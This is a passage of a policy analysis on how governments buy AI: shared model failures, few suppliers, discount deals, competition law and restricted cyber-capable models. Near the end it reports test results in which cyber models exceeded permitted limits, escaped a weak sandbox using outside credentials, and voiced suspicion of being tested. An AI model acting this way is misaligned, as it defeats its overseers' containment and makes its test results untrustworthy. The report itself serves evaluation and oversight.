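With p at 2% and J at 0.6%, β is about 0.29. This estimate rests on only 12 joint failures, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.14 and 0.5. If one model fails much more often than the other, the office can divide the number of shared failures by the better model's total failures, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* does (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

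The number of failures matters more than the number of tests for estimating shared errors. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to estimate which errors their judges shared. That many examples would yield about eight errors per judge at an error rate of 8%, but only two at 2%. The office can get more failures by adding difficult records, as long as it estimates β separately for ordinary and difficult records and weights the results by how often each kind occurs in real work.

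Testing can't show whether systems fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If each system fails once in 100,000 tasks, two independent systems would fail together once in ten billion, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, made this argument about software on which lives depend. An agency that needs such low failure rates has to list what the systems share, including clouds, integrators, base models and prompts, and make a cautious guess about how often they would fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise against treating unknown components as independent, so the agency should assume that a developer that won't say which cloud it uses shares one with the others.

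An estimate of β from ordinary work is also weak evidence of its value under deliberate attack. An intruder who can try thousands of hidden instructions will look for one that works on both models, so β could be much higher. To measure it, an agency would need outside testers to attack the two systems together.

### When a second model helps as a check

In the air force example, the main model alone would miss 40 cracks. A mechanic who checks every record on which the two models disagree would find 28 of them, and would also check 28 records where only the second model was wrong. The mechanic would therefore check 56 of the 2,000 records, and 12 cracks would remain undetected. If the models failed independently, about one crack would remain, and with a β of 0.6, about 24 would.

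Engineers used this kind of check in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The programs disconnected the system if their results differed too much, because the crew could fly safely without it. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs had a safe response to disagreement, which an office lacks if its staff have no time to look at the disputed records.

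Voting among models without a person involved is less dependable, because weaker models can outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

Tunctürk and colleagues had three models of very different quality read chemical hazard statements from web pages. The best made no mistakes in 90 attempts, the worst made 30, and a vote among the three made one. Voting protected against the worst model, but the study covered only nine chemicals, too few to show whether the vote was better or worse than the best model. The software that combines the answers can also fail, and the researchers estimate that failures on 5% of tasks would largely erase the vote's advantage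 over the middle model.

A buyer can make errors more independent by choosing a very different checker, but people then have to review many more cases. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a second frontier judge would catch about 40% of the first one's errors and send 6% or 7% of all cases to a person. A small open-weight judge, which is wrong about a third of the time, would catch about 55% of the errors and send roughly 35% of cases to a person. That much review makes sense for cracked aircraft parts, where missing an error is far worse than taking up a mechanic's time, but not for most office work.

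## When only a few companies can supply

A second model is useful as a replacement or a check only if another company can supply one. An office that wants help with unclassified letters can choose from many vendors. Far fewer qualify when a government wants a model near the frontier, from a domestic company, that can run on secret networks.

### How many suppliers are left

Most firms that sell AI to governments build on another company's model, so they don't count as independent sources when a government requires frontier capability. Requiring American ownership rules out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and the Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic. The table lists the remaining suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks.

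| Layer | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Proprietary frontier models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
| Open-weight models | NVIDIA; Reflection, which had published no model by July 2026 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Chip design | Mostly NVIDIA; Google and Amazon also design chips for their own clouds |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Almost entirely TSMC, in Taiwan |

Eight companies signed the agreements of May 2026, but firms that supply different layers of a system can't replace one another. If a system needs five firms, and each is independently available 99% of the time, all five are available at once only about 95% of the time. Some commentators still treat the number of companies as protection in itself. Roslyn Layton, a technology policy researcher writing for Federal News Network, argues that dividing the layers among the eight keeps any one company from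 becoming indispensable.

### Suppliers that own parts of one another

Several of the Pentagon's suppliers have also invested in developers that compete with one another.

| Investor | What it sells the Pentagon | Developers it has invested in |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips and open-weight models | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Reflection |
| Microsoft | Cloud | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Amazon | Cloud | OpenAI, Anthropic |
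| Google | Cloud and Gemini models | Anthropic, SpaceX |

These stakes vary widely. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after it restructured in October 2025, while Google held about 14% of Anthropic earlier that year, according to court filings.

Owning a stake in a rival slightly weakens a company's reason to compete with it. Suppose Google and Anthropic are bidding for an order that would bring either company $10 million in profit. With a 14% stake in Anthropic, Google would give up its $1.4 million share of Anthropic's profit by winning the order, but it would still gain $8.6 million overall, which is a strong reason to bid. NVIDIA, by contrast, earns money from chips whichever developer wins, and it probably prefers many competing customers to one powerful one.

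The investors' role as suppliers of cloud computing looks more worrying than their share of the profits. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals can make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and can give the cloud company sensitive information about the developer's technology and business. A government that dropped one of these developers for another might still be paying the same cloud company.

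### What small numbers do to a competition

Suppose each supplier's cost of doing a job lies somewhere between $80 million and $120 million, with every value equally likely, and the cheapest supplier wins at a price just below the second-cheapest supplier's cost. With n bidders, the expected price in millions of dollars is

price = 80 + 40 × 2 / (n + 1)

The expected price is $88.9 million with eight bidders, $96 million with four, $100 million with three and $106.7 million with two. Losing one bidder therefore raises the expected price more when there are few bidders. The formula doesn't apply to a single bidder, whose price depends on how badly the government needs the work done.

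Small numbers also make it easier for firms to keep prices high without ever discussing it. Suppose n equal firms share a yearly profit of π as long as nobody undercuts the others. A firm that undercuts takes the whole π once, after which competition removes everyone's profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit. Holding back pays if

π / (n × (1 − δ)) > π, or δ > 1 − 1/n

Eight firms can sustain price coordination only if δ, the weight each places on future profits relative to current ones, exceeds 0.875. With three firms, the threshold falls to 0.67. Such coordination is difficult in frontier AI because the products differ and the leader keeps changing, so a firm can't count on next year's share. Nobody seems to have found evidence that developers coordinate on government prices.

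A more immediate danger is that the government can't enforce its own safety rules without losing too many suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 70% chance of meeting a minimum safety standard, independently of the others. A government with eight candidates almost always has at least two that pass. With three candidates, it has fewer than two about 22% of the time, and officials must then rely on at most one vendor or lower the standard. If the Pentagon had excluded every developer whose agents are known to have reached outside systems without authorisation, it would have kept only one of its three proprietary suppliers, xAI.

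A supplier can remain important to a government that is trying to stop using it. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it better than the alternatives, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. In May 2026, Michael called Anthropic a supply chain risk but described its Mythos model as a "separate national security moment". Mythos has advanced cyber capabilities. A threat to stop buying is less convincing when officials are still interested in the supplier's next product.

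Suppliers can also depend on the government. A company that builds secure facilities and hires cleared staff for one department may have little other use for them. It then needs the department's orders about as much as the department needs its product, and each may tolerate poor behaviour from the other. NASA and Boeing were in a somewhat similar position with Starliner.

### From 51 defence contractors to five

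The Pentagon's supplier base has shrunk before. Its report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counted 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors in the 1990s and five by 2022: Lockheed Martin, RTX (then called Raytheon Technologies), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft suppliers fell from eight to three.

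The government had encouraged much of this consolidation. Military budgets were falling after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon leaders told executives at a dinner that they expected many of the companies to disappear. Mergers were supposed to save money by spreading factories' fixed costs over more orders.

Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan (2020) studied the effects of defence mergers in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*. When two missile makers merged, for instance, the missile market became more concentrated, but the market for a product that only one of them made did not. They used these differences between markets to separate the effect of concentration from general changes in defence spending.

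They found that concentration made purchasing less competitive. A larger share of spending went to contracts that had no competition or attracted only one bid. The Pentagon also shifted from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, so the government bears more of the risk of overruns.

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that consolidation significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems or total spending in the affected markets. They infer that the Pentagon's power as a buyer kept the companies from raising prices, since it is often the only customer for what they make. Savings from the mergers might also have offset some of the harm. The study measures costs, so it can't show whether the surviving companies made worse weapons or fewer inventions than 51 companies would have.

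Buyer power gives the government little protection when it buys AI. A missile maker that loses the Pentagon has almost nobody else to sell to, whereas the largest AI developers earn nearly all their revenue from other customers. But those commercial sales let an agency compare its price for ChatGPT with what a bank pays, which it can't do for a cruise missile. This check is weakest for versions that a developer makes only for classified work.

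### The near-free offers of 2025

GSA tries to give civilian agencies buying power through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, defended the idea in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) by asking whether people would rather have 50 agencies negotiate separately for similar services.

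In August 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic matched the offer within days, and Google and xAI then offered lower prices.

| Developer | Offer in 2025 | What followed |
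|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage prices, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, for all three branches of government | Extended to 31 October 2026, then 40% off usage prices |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Still running, until March 2027 |

An agency could have bought all four for $2.89. The offers let agencies try models they might never have budgeted for, and the prices look like fierce competition. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for technology products, said some agencies used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. She also said prices would "eventually increase".

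GSA's estimate of the savings is much less convincing. In September GSA said the AI deals had saved about $1.4 billion and extended access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, more than twice what the government used to pay for each ChatGPT user, though many employees had access to several products. A discount saves no money if the employee never uses the product or the agency would not otherwise have bought it, and OpenAI counted just over one million government users, including state and local ones.

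Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the low prices gave the developers a foothold in agencies. Staff build projects and habits around a tool, so switching is costly even if the agency can export its data. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her warning that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Suppose switching to an equally good model would cost an agency $300 a user. Its current vendor could charge up to $300 more per user than the rival over the next contract, more than enough to make up for a free year that used to cost $191.

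The renewals partly support Tillipman. Prices rose from almost nothing to half or more of the commercial rate within about 15 months. But OpenAI and Anthropic dropped minimum orders, so an agency can send some work to each and pay only for what it uses. Paying by use suits a buyer with several vendors better than paying a fee for every employee on every product.

Usage pricing also makes bills hard to predict. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites Gartner analysts who say vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. The two discounts are also hard to compare, because a model that costs twice as much per token but needs half as many tokens for a job costs the same. An agency therefore has to measure the cost of its own tasks.

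The offers seem to have widened the choice among the largest developers while making it harder for other companies to join them. A start-up with no other source of money can't afford to give its product to the whole government for a year, as Google can. Google still charges 47 cents, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for use. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that the package also includes discounts on Google's cloud services, so agencies that chose Gemini for its low price may end up depending on Google's cloud.

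GSA could show which effect was stronger by publishing how many agencies used at least two of the models during the free period and how many moved work between them after prices rose. An agency that spent the year with a single product has mostly learned how to use that product, so it knows less about what it would lose by leaving than an agency that tried all four.

### Open-weight models and quicker approval

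Open-weight models could reduce a government's dependence on a few developers because the government can run them itself. NVIDIA's agreement with the Pentagon covers its open-weight Nemotron models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models improve safety and security because users can inspect them, according to TechSpot. Inspection does help outside testers, although nobody can read a model's parameters the way an engineer reads ordinary code. A government that runs an open-weight model itself also has to maintain the model and its safeguards.

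NVIDIA sells chips for running AI models, so it has a commercial reason to publish models of its own. An agency that replaces ChatGPT with NVIDIA's Nemotron no longer depends on OpenAI but may depend on NVIDIA for both the model and the hardware.

Reflection is an even less certain alternative. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its investors include NVIDIA and 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Backing a firm with no published model can be a reasonable way to get a new supplier, and NASA took a similar risk with SpaceX. But NASA chose SpaceX through a competition. The Pentagon has not explained why it chose Reflection over other start-ups, and the Trump family connection makes an explanation more important.

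Faster approval would help more firms than any single investment. Newer AI suppliers say the military has cut the time it takes to bring a product onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three months, Republic World reports. A start-up that spends $2 million a month would spend $36 million during an 18-month wait and $6 million during a three-month wait. However, these suppliers benefited from the change, and the Pentagon's own review in October still listed obstacles for small firms as an open question. It is also unclear how much of the time saved came from removing paperwork and how much from doing fewer security checks.

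### A bill to require competition

The *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* would deal with concentration by law. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House, drafted the House version in April 2025, and Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, have sponsored one in the Senate. The bill would require the Pentagon to

- hold a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models, which it defines broadly enough to include many small models;
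- reduce barriers for small businesses and firms new to defence;
- favour technology that works across several clouds, unless this is infeasible or a substantial danger to national security;
- publish a yearly report on competition and market concentration in AI.

The bill would also stop a "covered provider" from using the department's data to improve its commercial products without permission. A provider is covered if its Pentagon contracts total at least $50 million in any of the previous five fiscal years. The bill does not specify whether to count a contract's ceiling or the money the department has committed. OpenAI's 2025 award would meet the threshold if its $200 million ceiling counts, but not if only the $2 million committed at signing does. A developer that sells to the Pentagon only through an integrator might not be covered.

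The yearly report may be the most useful part, because outsiders can't currently see how many bids the Pentagon receives for AI orders. The rule on competition would do less, because it can't create a second bidder where only one model has approval. Carril and Duggan's results also show how easily a formal competition can attract only one bid. The rule might also prevent the Pentagon from promising a production order to the winner of a prototype competition, which seems to encourage private research.

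The bill does not appear to have become law by late November 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, less than two weeks before the first report would be due.

### Whether a government-only clause shrinks the field

Rules meant to protect the government can drive suppliers away. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* made this objection to the first draft of GSA's contract clause for AI. The think tank argued that unusual terms would force developers to maintain a separate federal version of each product, which would raise prices, slow updates and reduce the number of suppliers. It wanted a short set of rules for every contract, with stricter ones only for the orders that need them.

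Tillipman (2026) agreed in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the burden would fall hardest on small and mid-sized firms. Under that draft, even a small contractor would have had to be responsible for a large developer's compliance. Size matters because much of the compliance cost is fixed. If compliance costs $3 million and sales earn a 20% margin, a firm expecting $100 million in government sales makes $17 million after compliance, while a firm expecting $10 million loses $1 million and does not bid.

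Tillipman nevertheless supported much of the clause, including testing rights, the right to move to another supplier and limits on the use of government data. She objected to a ban on refusals based on a vendor's own policies, because some of those refusals are meant to stop a model from giving unreliable answers. The ban would also have excluded any developer that insisted on its usage policy.

The final clause is considerably less demanding. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that subcontractors take on the clause's duties only if they handle government data, and that the clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down a system at 25% of the affected order. It still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

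The clause does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to developers of "fully open" models, who publish the architecture, code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models with only published weights. The distinction makes sense because weights alone do not show what data a developer used to train a model. The exemption could favour NVIDIA, which has published much of Nemotron's training data, over developers that release only weights.

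In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomes many improvements but says parts of the clause could still "hamper technology companies from participating". The largest developers have stayed. OpenAI's renewal includes GSA's AI terms, and Anthropic signed its own renewal about a week after the clause took effect. Their decisions are weak evidence of how the clause affects small firms, the ones the critics worried about. GSA could check for that effect by comparing the number and size of bidders on similar orders before and after 19 October 2026.

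### Governments without a frontier developer

For most governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all foreign suppliers subject to the same country's laws. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval.

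The US government can also restrict exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of the weights of the most advanced proprietary models to many countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but a later administration could issue another.

Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a year for its own reasons, and each supplying country has a 2% chance of cutting off all its vendors at once. The chance of losing every supplier is then

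| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 11.8% |
| Two American | 3.0% |
| Four American | 2.0% |
| One American and one from another country | 1.4% |

This example uses invented probabilities and treats the two countries' actions as independent. It shows why a weaker model from a second country may be a better backup than a third or fourth strong model from the first country.

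France has a domestic alternative in Mistral, a Paris developer that has a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry. Canada has Cohere, based in Toronto. Both companies rely heavily on NVIDIA chips, so even buying a domestic model leaves a government dependent on the United States. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a fully open model, in 2025. Any government can run it, but it is well behind the most capable models.

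A government that can't afford to fund a developer can keep copies of open-weight models on its own machines. It would still have those copies if export rules stopped it from getting the next version. Chinese open-weight models would add a second supplying country, but the government would then depend on Chinese developers for updates and have to worry about hidden weaknesses. For sensitive work, a lower-performing American or European open-weight model is probably the safer backup, provided the government has chips to run it and staff who have practised using it.

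## Capabilities that serve both defence and attack

An agency that wants AI to find weaknesses in its own software has very few suppliers to choose from. This capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve civilian or defensive ends as well as harmful or military ones. A model that finds a flaw for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for an intruder. Adding suppliers therefore adds risk, because each further vendor, network and contractor gives someone another chance to steal or misuse the model.

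### How much risk each supplier adds

Suppose each of the Pentagon's eight classified-network suppliers has a 2% chance each year of a serious theft, such as of a model's trained parameters. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, compared with 2% for a single supplier. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a measured rate of model theft.

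This comparison overstates the added risk, because the models exist whether or not the government buys them. Suppose 1.8 percentage points of each supplier's 2% risk of theft come from its own offices and commercial business, and only 0.2 from its government work. The chance of a theft from at least one of the eight companies is then 13.7% if the government buys from one and 14.9% if it buys from all of them. Buying from the other seven therefore adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk instead of 13. The risk of theft doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

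Government work can also make the theft of a model more harmful, because a version for classified use may refuse fewer requests than the public one. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, pushes agencies towards running copies on their own machines, and someone has to guard each copy. If several models run in one cloud, a single break-in could expose them all.

An outsider can do harm without having the model's parameters. Someone with a working login can use the model until the developer notices, and someone who can send it enough questions can train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese laboratories of sending American models millions of queries for this purpose.

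These risks depend more on the number of users than on the number of vendors. If each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 organisations and 53% with 150. A developer can close a leaked account but can't recall stolen parameters.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber skills, and a private online group also gained access without authorisation. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Bloomberg it had no evidence that the access extended beyond one contractor's environment.

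### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic gave it to 40 to 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, and they mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

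The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign communications and also protects American ones, was among the organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few weeks earlier. Two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, banks and power plants, had no access, and the Treasury was still negotiating for it. In June, technology leaders at several agencies still lacked clear White House guidance on how to get and use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

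The White House opposed Anthropic's plan in April to add about 70 companies to its programme. Officials worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. After weeks of work with government and industry, Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

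The terms then changed several times in a few weeks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, gives most of the dates.

| 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| April | 40 to 50 organisations | Anthropic selects them |
| 9 June | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic works with the government on the release of Mythos 5 |
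| 12 June | No customers | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals |
| Late June | More than 100 American companies and agencies | The government clears them |
| 30 June | Anthropic's partners again | The Commerce Department lifts its controls |
| November | Organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programme | Public-sector teams on the government cloud meet extra requirements |

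The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and its safeguarded public version, Fable 5, for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting access back. Park (2026) explains in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* that the permission also covered their non-American staff.

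Meanwhile, parts of the NSA had lost access to the model, though they may have kept earlier versions, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A week before the order, Trump had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off a system their staff depend on. The interruption began with the government's own export rules, so a second supplier would have helped the NSA only if the Commerce Department had not restricted that supplier's model too. Officials might have restricted any model with the same skills.

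Since then Anthropic has moved from limiting access to a short list of partners towards vetting applicants. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the arrangement in November. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through an expanded verification programme, and business customers outside the programme can use the model through a code-scanning product. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model but blocks tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

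On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for government customers (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) adds that approved customers may use it there on work covered by American arms-export rules. The Pentagon still excludes Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the NSA can use this version.

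### Who could use Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety framework. It began selling Astra that month but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that access went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security work. OpenAI planned to extend access to everyone in the programme and to work with national laboratories on testing industrial systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by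 default, customers may send requests only from approved networks. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

Such a model can also go beyond its instructions when its user means no harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07% of test runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weak enclosure, on tasks that it could mostly solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A buyer can't rank the two products on these figures, because the developers ran different tests and reported on their own models. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says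 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Several suppliers of a rare capability

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, no other developer had shown a comparable product. OpenAI had one by November. An agency that insisted on two suppliers from the start would have waited about seven months while its networks stayed exposed. It would have done better to start with Mythos and prepare its contracts, security approvals and staff for a second supplier.

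A less capable model can serve as the backup. In a test of 1,829 known software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and its Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. An agency that lost access to Mythos and switched to a model as good as Opus would find about nine-tenths as many of these flaws. But published flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, so the gap in real work could be wider.

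Two models are also more useful for finding software flaws than the better one alone. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched it with several generations of frontier models. Both results come from companies with a commercial interest, but they are consistent with each other.

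Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each of two models misses 200, half of them from a shared cause. If the other misses are independent, both models miss about 110 of the same flaws. A defender who repairs everything the first model finds leaves 200 flaws, and an intruder with the second model can find about 90 of those. A defender who uses both models leaves about 110, which neither model can find. Being unable to buy one of the models is therefore a bigger handicap when finding flaws than when summarising documents, because an intruder may have the model the defender lacks.

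The Pentagon has put itself in roughly that position. In May, Emil Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", Washington Technology reported. If it can't use Mythos, it may have only OpenAI for the strongest cyber work until Google or another developer offers an equally capable model. The department could make a narrow exception for defensive work on its own networks, running Anthropic's model on government machines, while keeping Claude out of operations. NSPM-11 allows similar waivers for contracts that it tells agencies to end, although the designation is based on a different law.

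The policy on access may favour a small number of developers. An executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* points out that NSPM-11 calls for many suppliers, while the order provides early access through chosen "trusted partners". Firms that already have strong models and close relations with officials are likely to benefit most.

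### Secret findings

Under the executive order, the process for identifying the most capable models is classified. NSPM-11 has a classified annex and lets agencies publish their standard test methods only "where appropriate". There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and developers won't hand over unreleased models if their rivals can read the results.

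A developer can't repair a fault it doesn't know about. Suppose government testers find a way to make one vendor's model follow hidden instructions, and each of two other vendors' models has a 50% chance of sharing the weakness. If the testers tell only the first vendor, they leave an average of one other vulnerable model in use. The more suppliers a government has, the more companies may need the warning.

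Secrecy also leaves the public poorly informed. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The remark spread widely. An official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised test of internal networks. Without a published account, outsiders can't tell how much of the original claim was true.

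Britain has shown that a government can publish more, telling buyers what they need to know about the danger without giving instructions for an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, on a simulated company network in which the testers had planted no route for an attacker. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more access at the start than it intended, and that nobody was defending the network as a real security team would.

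Agencies could handle faults in the models themselves the way software flaws are usually handled, by telling every affected company privately, setting a deadline for repairs, and publishing afterwards. The June order already directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Extending it to cover faults in AI models would be a fairly small step.

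### A state that tests models and uses them to attack

The NSA helps decide which models count as most capable, helps write the test methods for national security AI and works with developers on security. It also attacks foreign networks. If its testers use a new model to find a serious flaw in a common program, the defensive half of the agency wants the maker to repair it, but the offensive half may want it left unrepaired for use in attacks.

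The NSA has made a bad decision about disclosing a software flaw before. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. In 2017 an anonymous group published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and attackers soon used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The United States has a process in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw, and its published charter favours disclosure. But the process was designed for flaws found by people, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped write exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel alone. A committee that spent an hour on each would need almost 15 working weeks to consider them.

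The conflict could also affect how testers judge a model. Officials who want a model for offensive work have less reason to recommend that it refuse more requests, and the contract document on "minimal refusal rates" suggests that some Pentagon staff wanted fewer refusals. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos partly to protect the government's own supply. Its fear of misuse may have been sincere, but outsiders could not tell how much of its opposition came from that fear and how much from wanting to keep priority access.

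Having the people who break into networks for a living also test AI models has advantages. They are probably the best judges of whether a model can do the same, and a state that runs a model on its own secret systems has strong reasons to want it safe. Britain keeps its tester in a civilian department, but the country's signals intelligence staff said they got access to Mythos through that tester, so formal separation doesn't keep the two bodies' interests apart. A firmer safeguard would be a rule that flaws found during pre-release testing go to the software's maker by default. Officials who wanted an exception would have to justify it to someone outside the NSA and report the number of exceptions to Congress.

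### What armed forces want from research

Military buyers may also draw research towards their own needs. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, and this head start helped make them the usual type in civilian power stations, whether or not they were the best choice. Money is unlikely to have that effect on the largest AI developers, because Pentagon awards are small compared with their revenue. Defence work could more plausibly shift their research by taking up scarce staff. A developer may have only a few dozen people who understand both AI safety and network attacks, and several defence projects could occupy most of them. A small firm that depends on military orders has much less freedom to choose what it researches.

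Some of what the military wants is useful to everyone. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue given objectives, which is as useful for an attack as for any other purpose. Research on getting a model to decline a harmful order from an authorised user has no obvious military sponsor. A civilian agency could fund that work separately. Outsiders could also compare the subjects of a developer's published safety research before and after a large defence contract, although they would miss any work the developer had moved into classified settings.

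### The case for giving many defenders access

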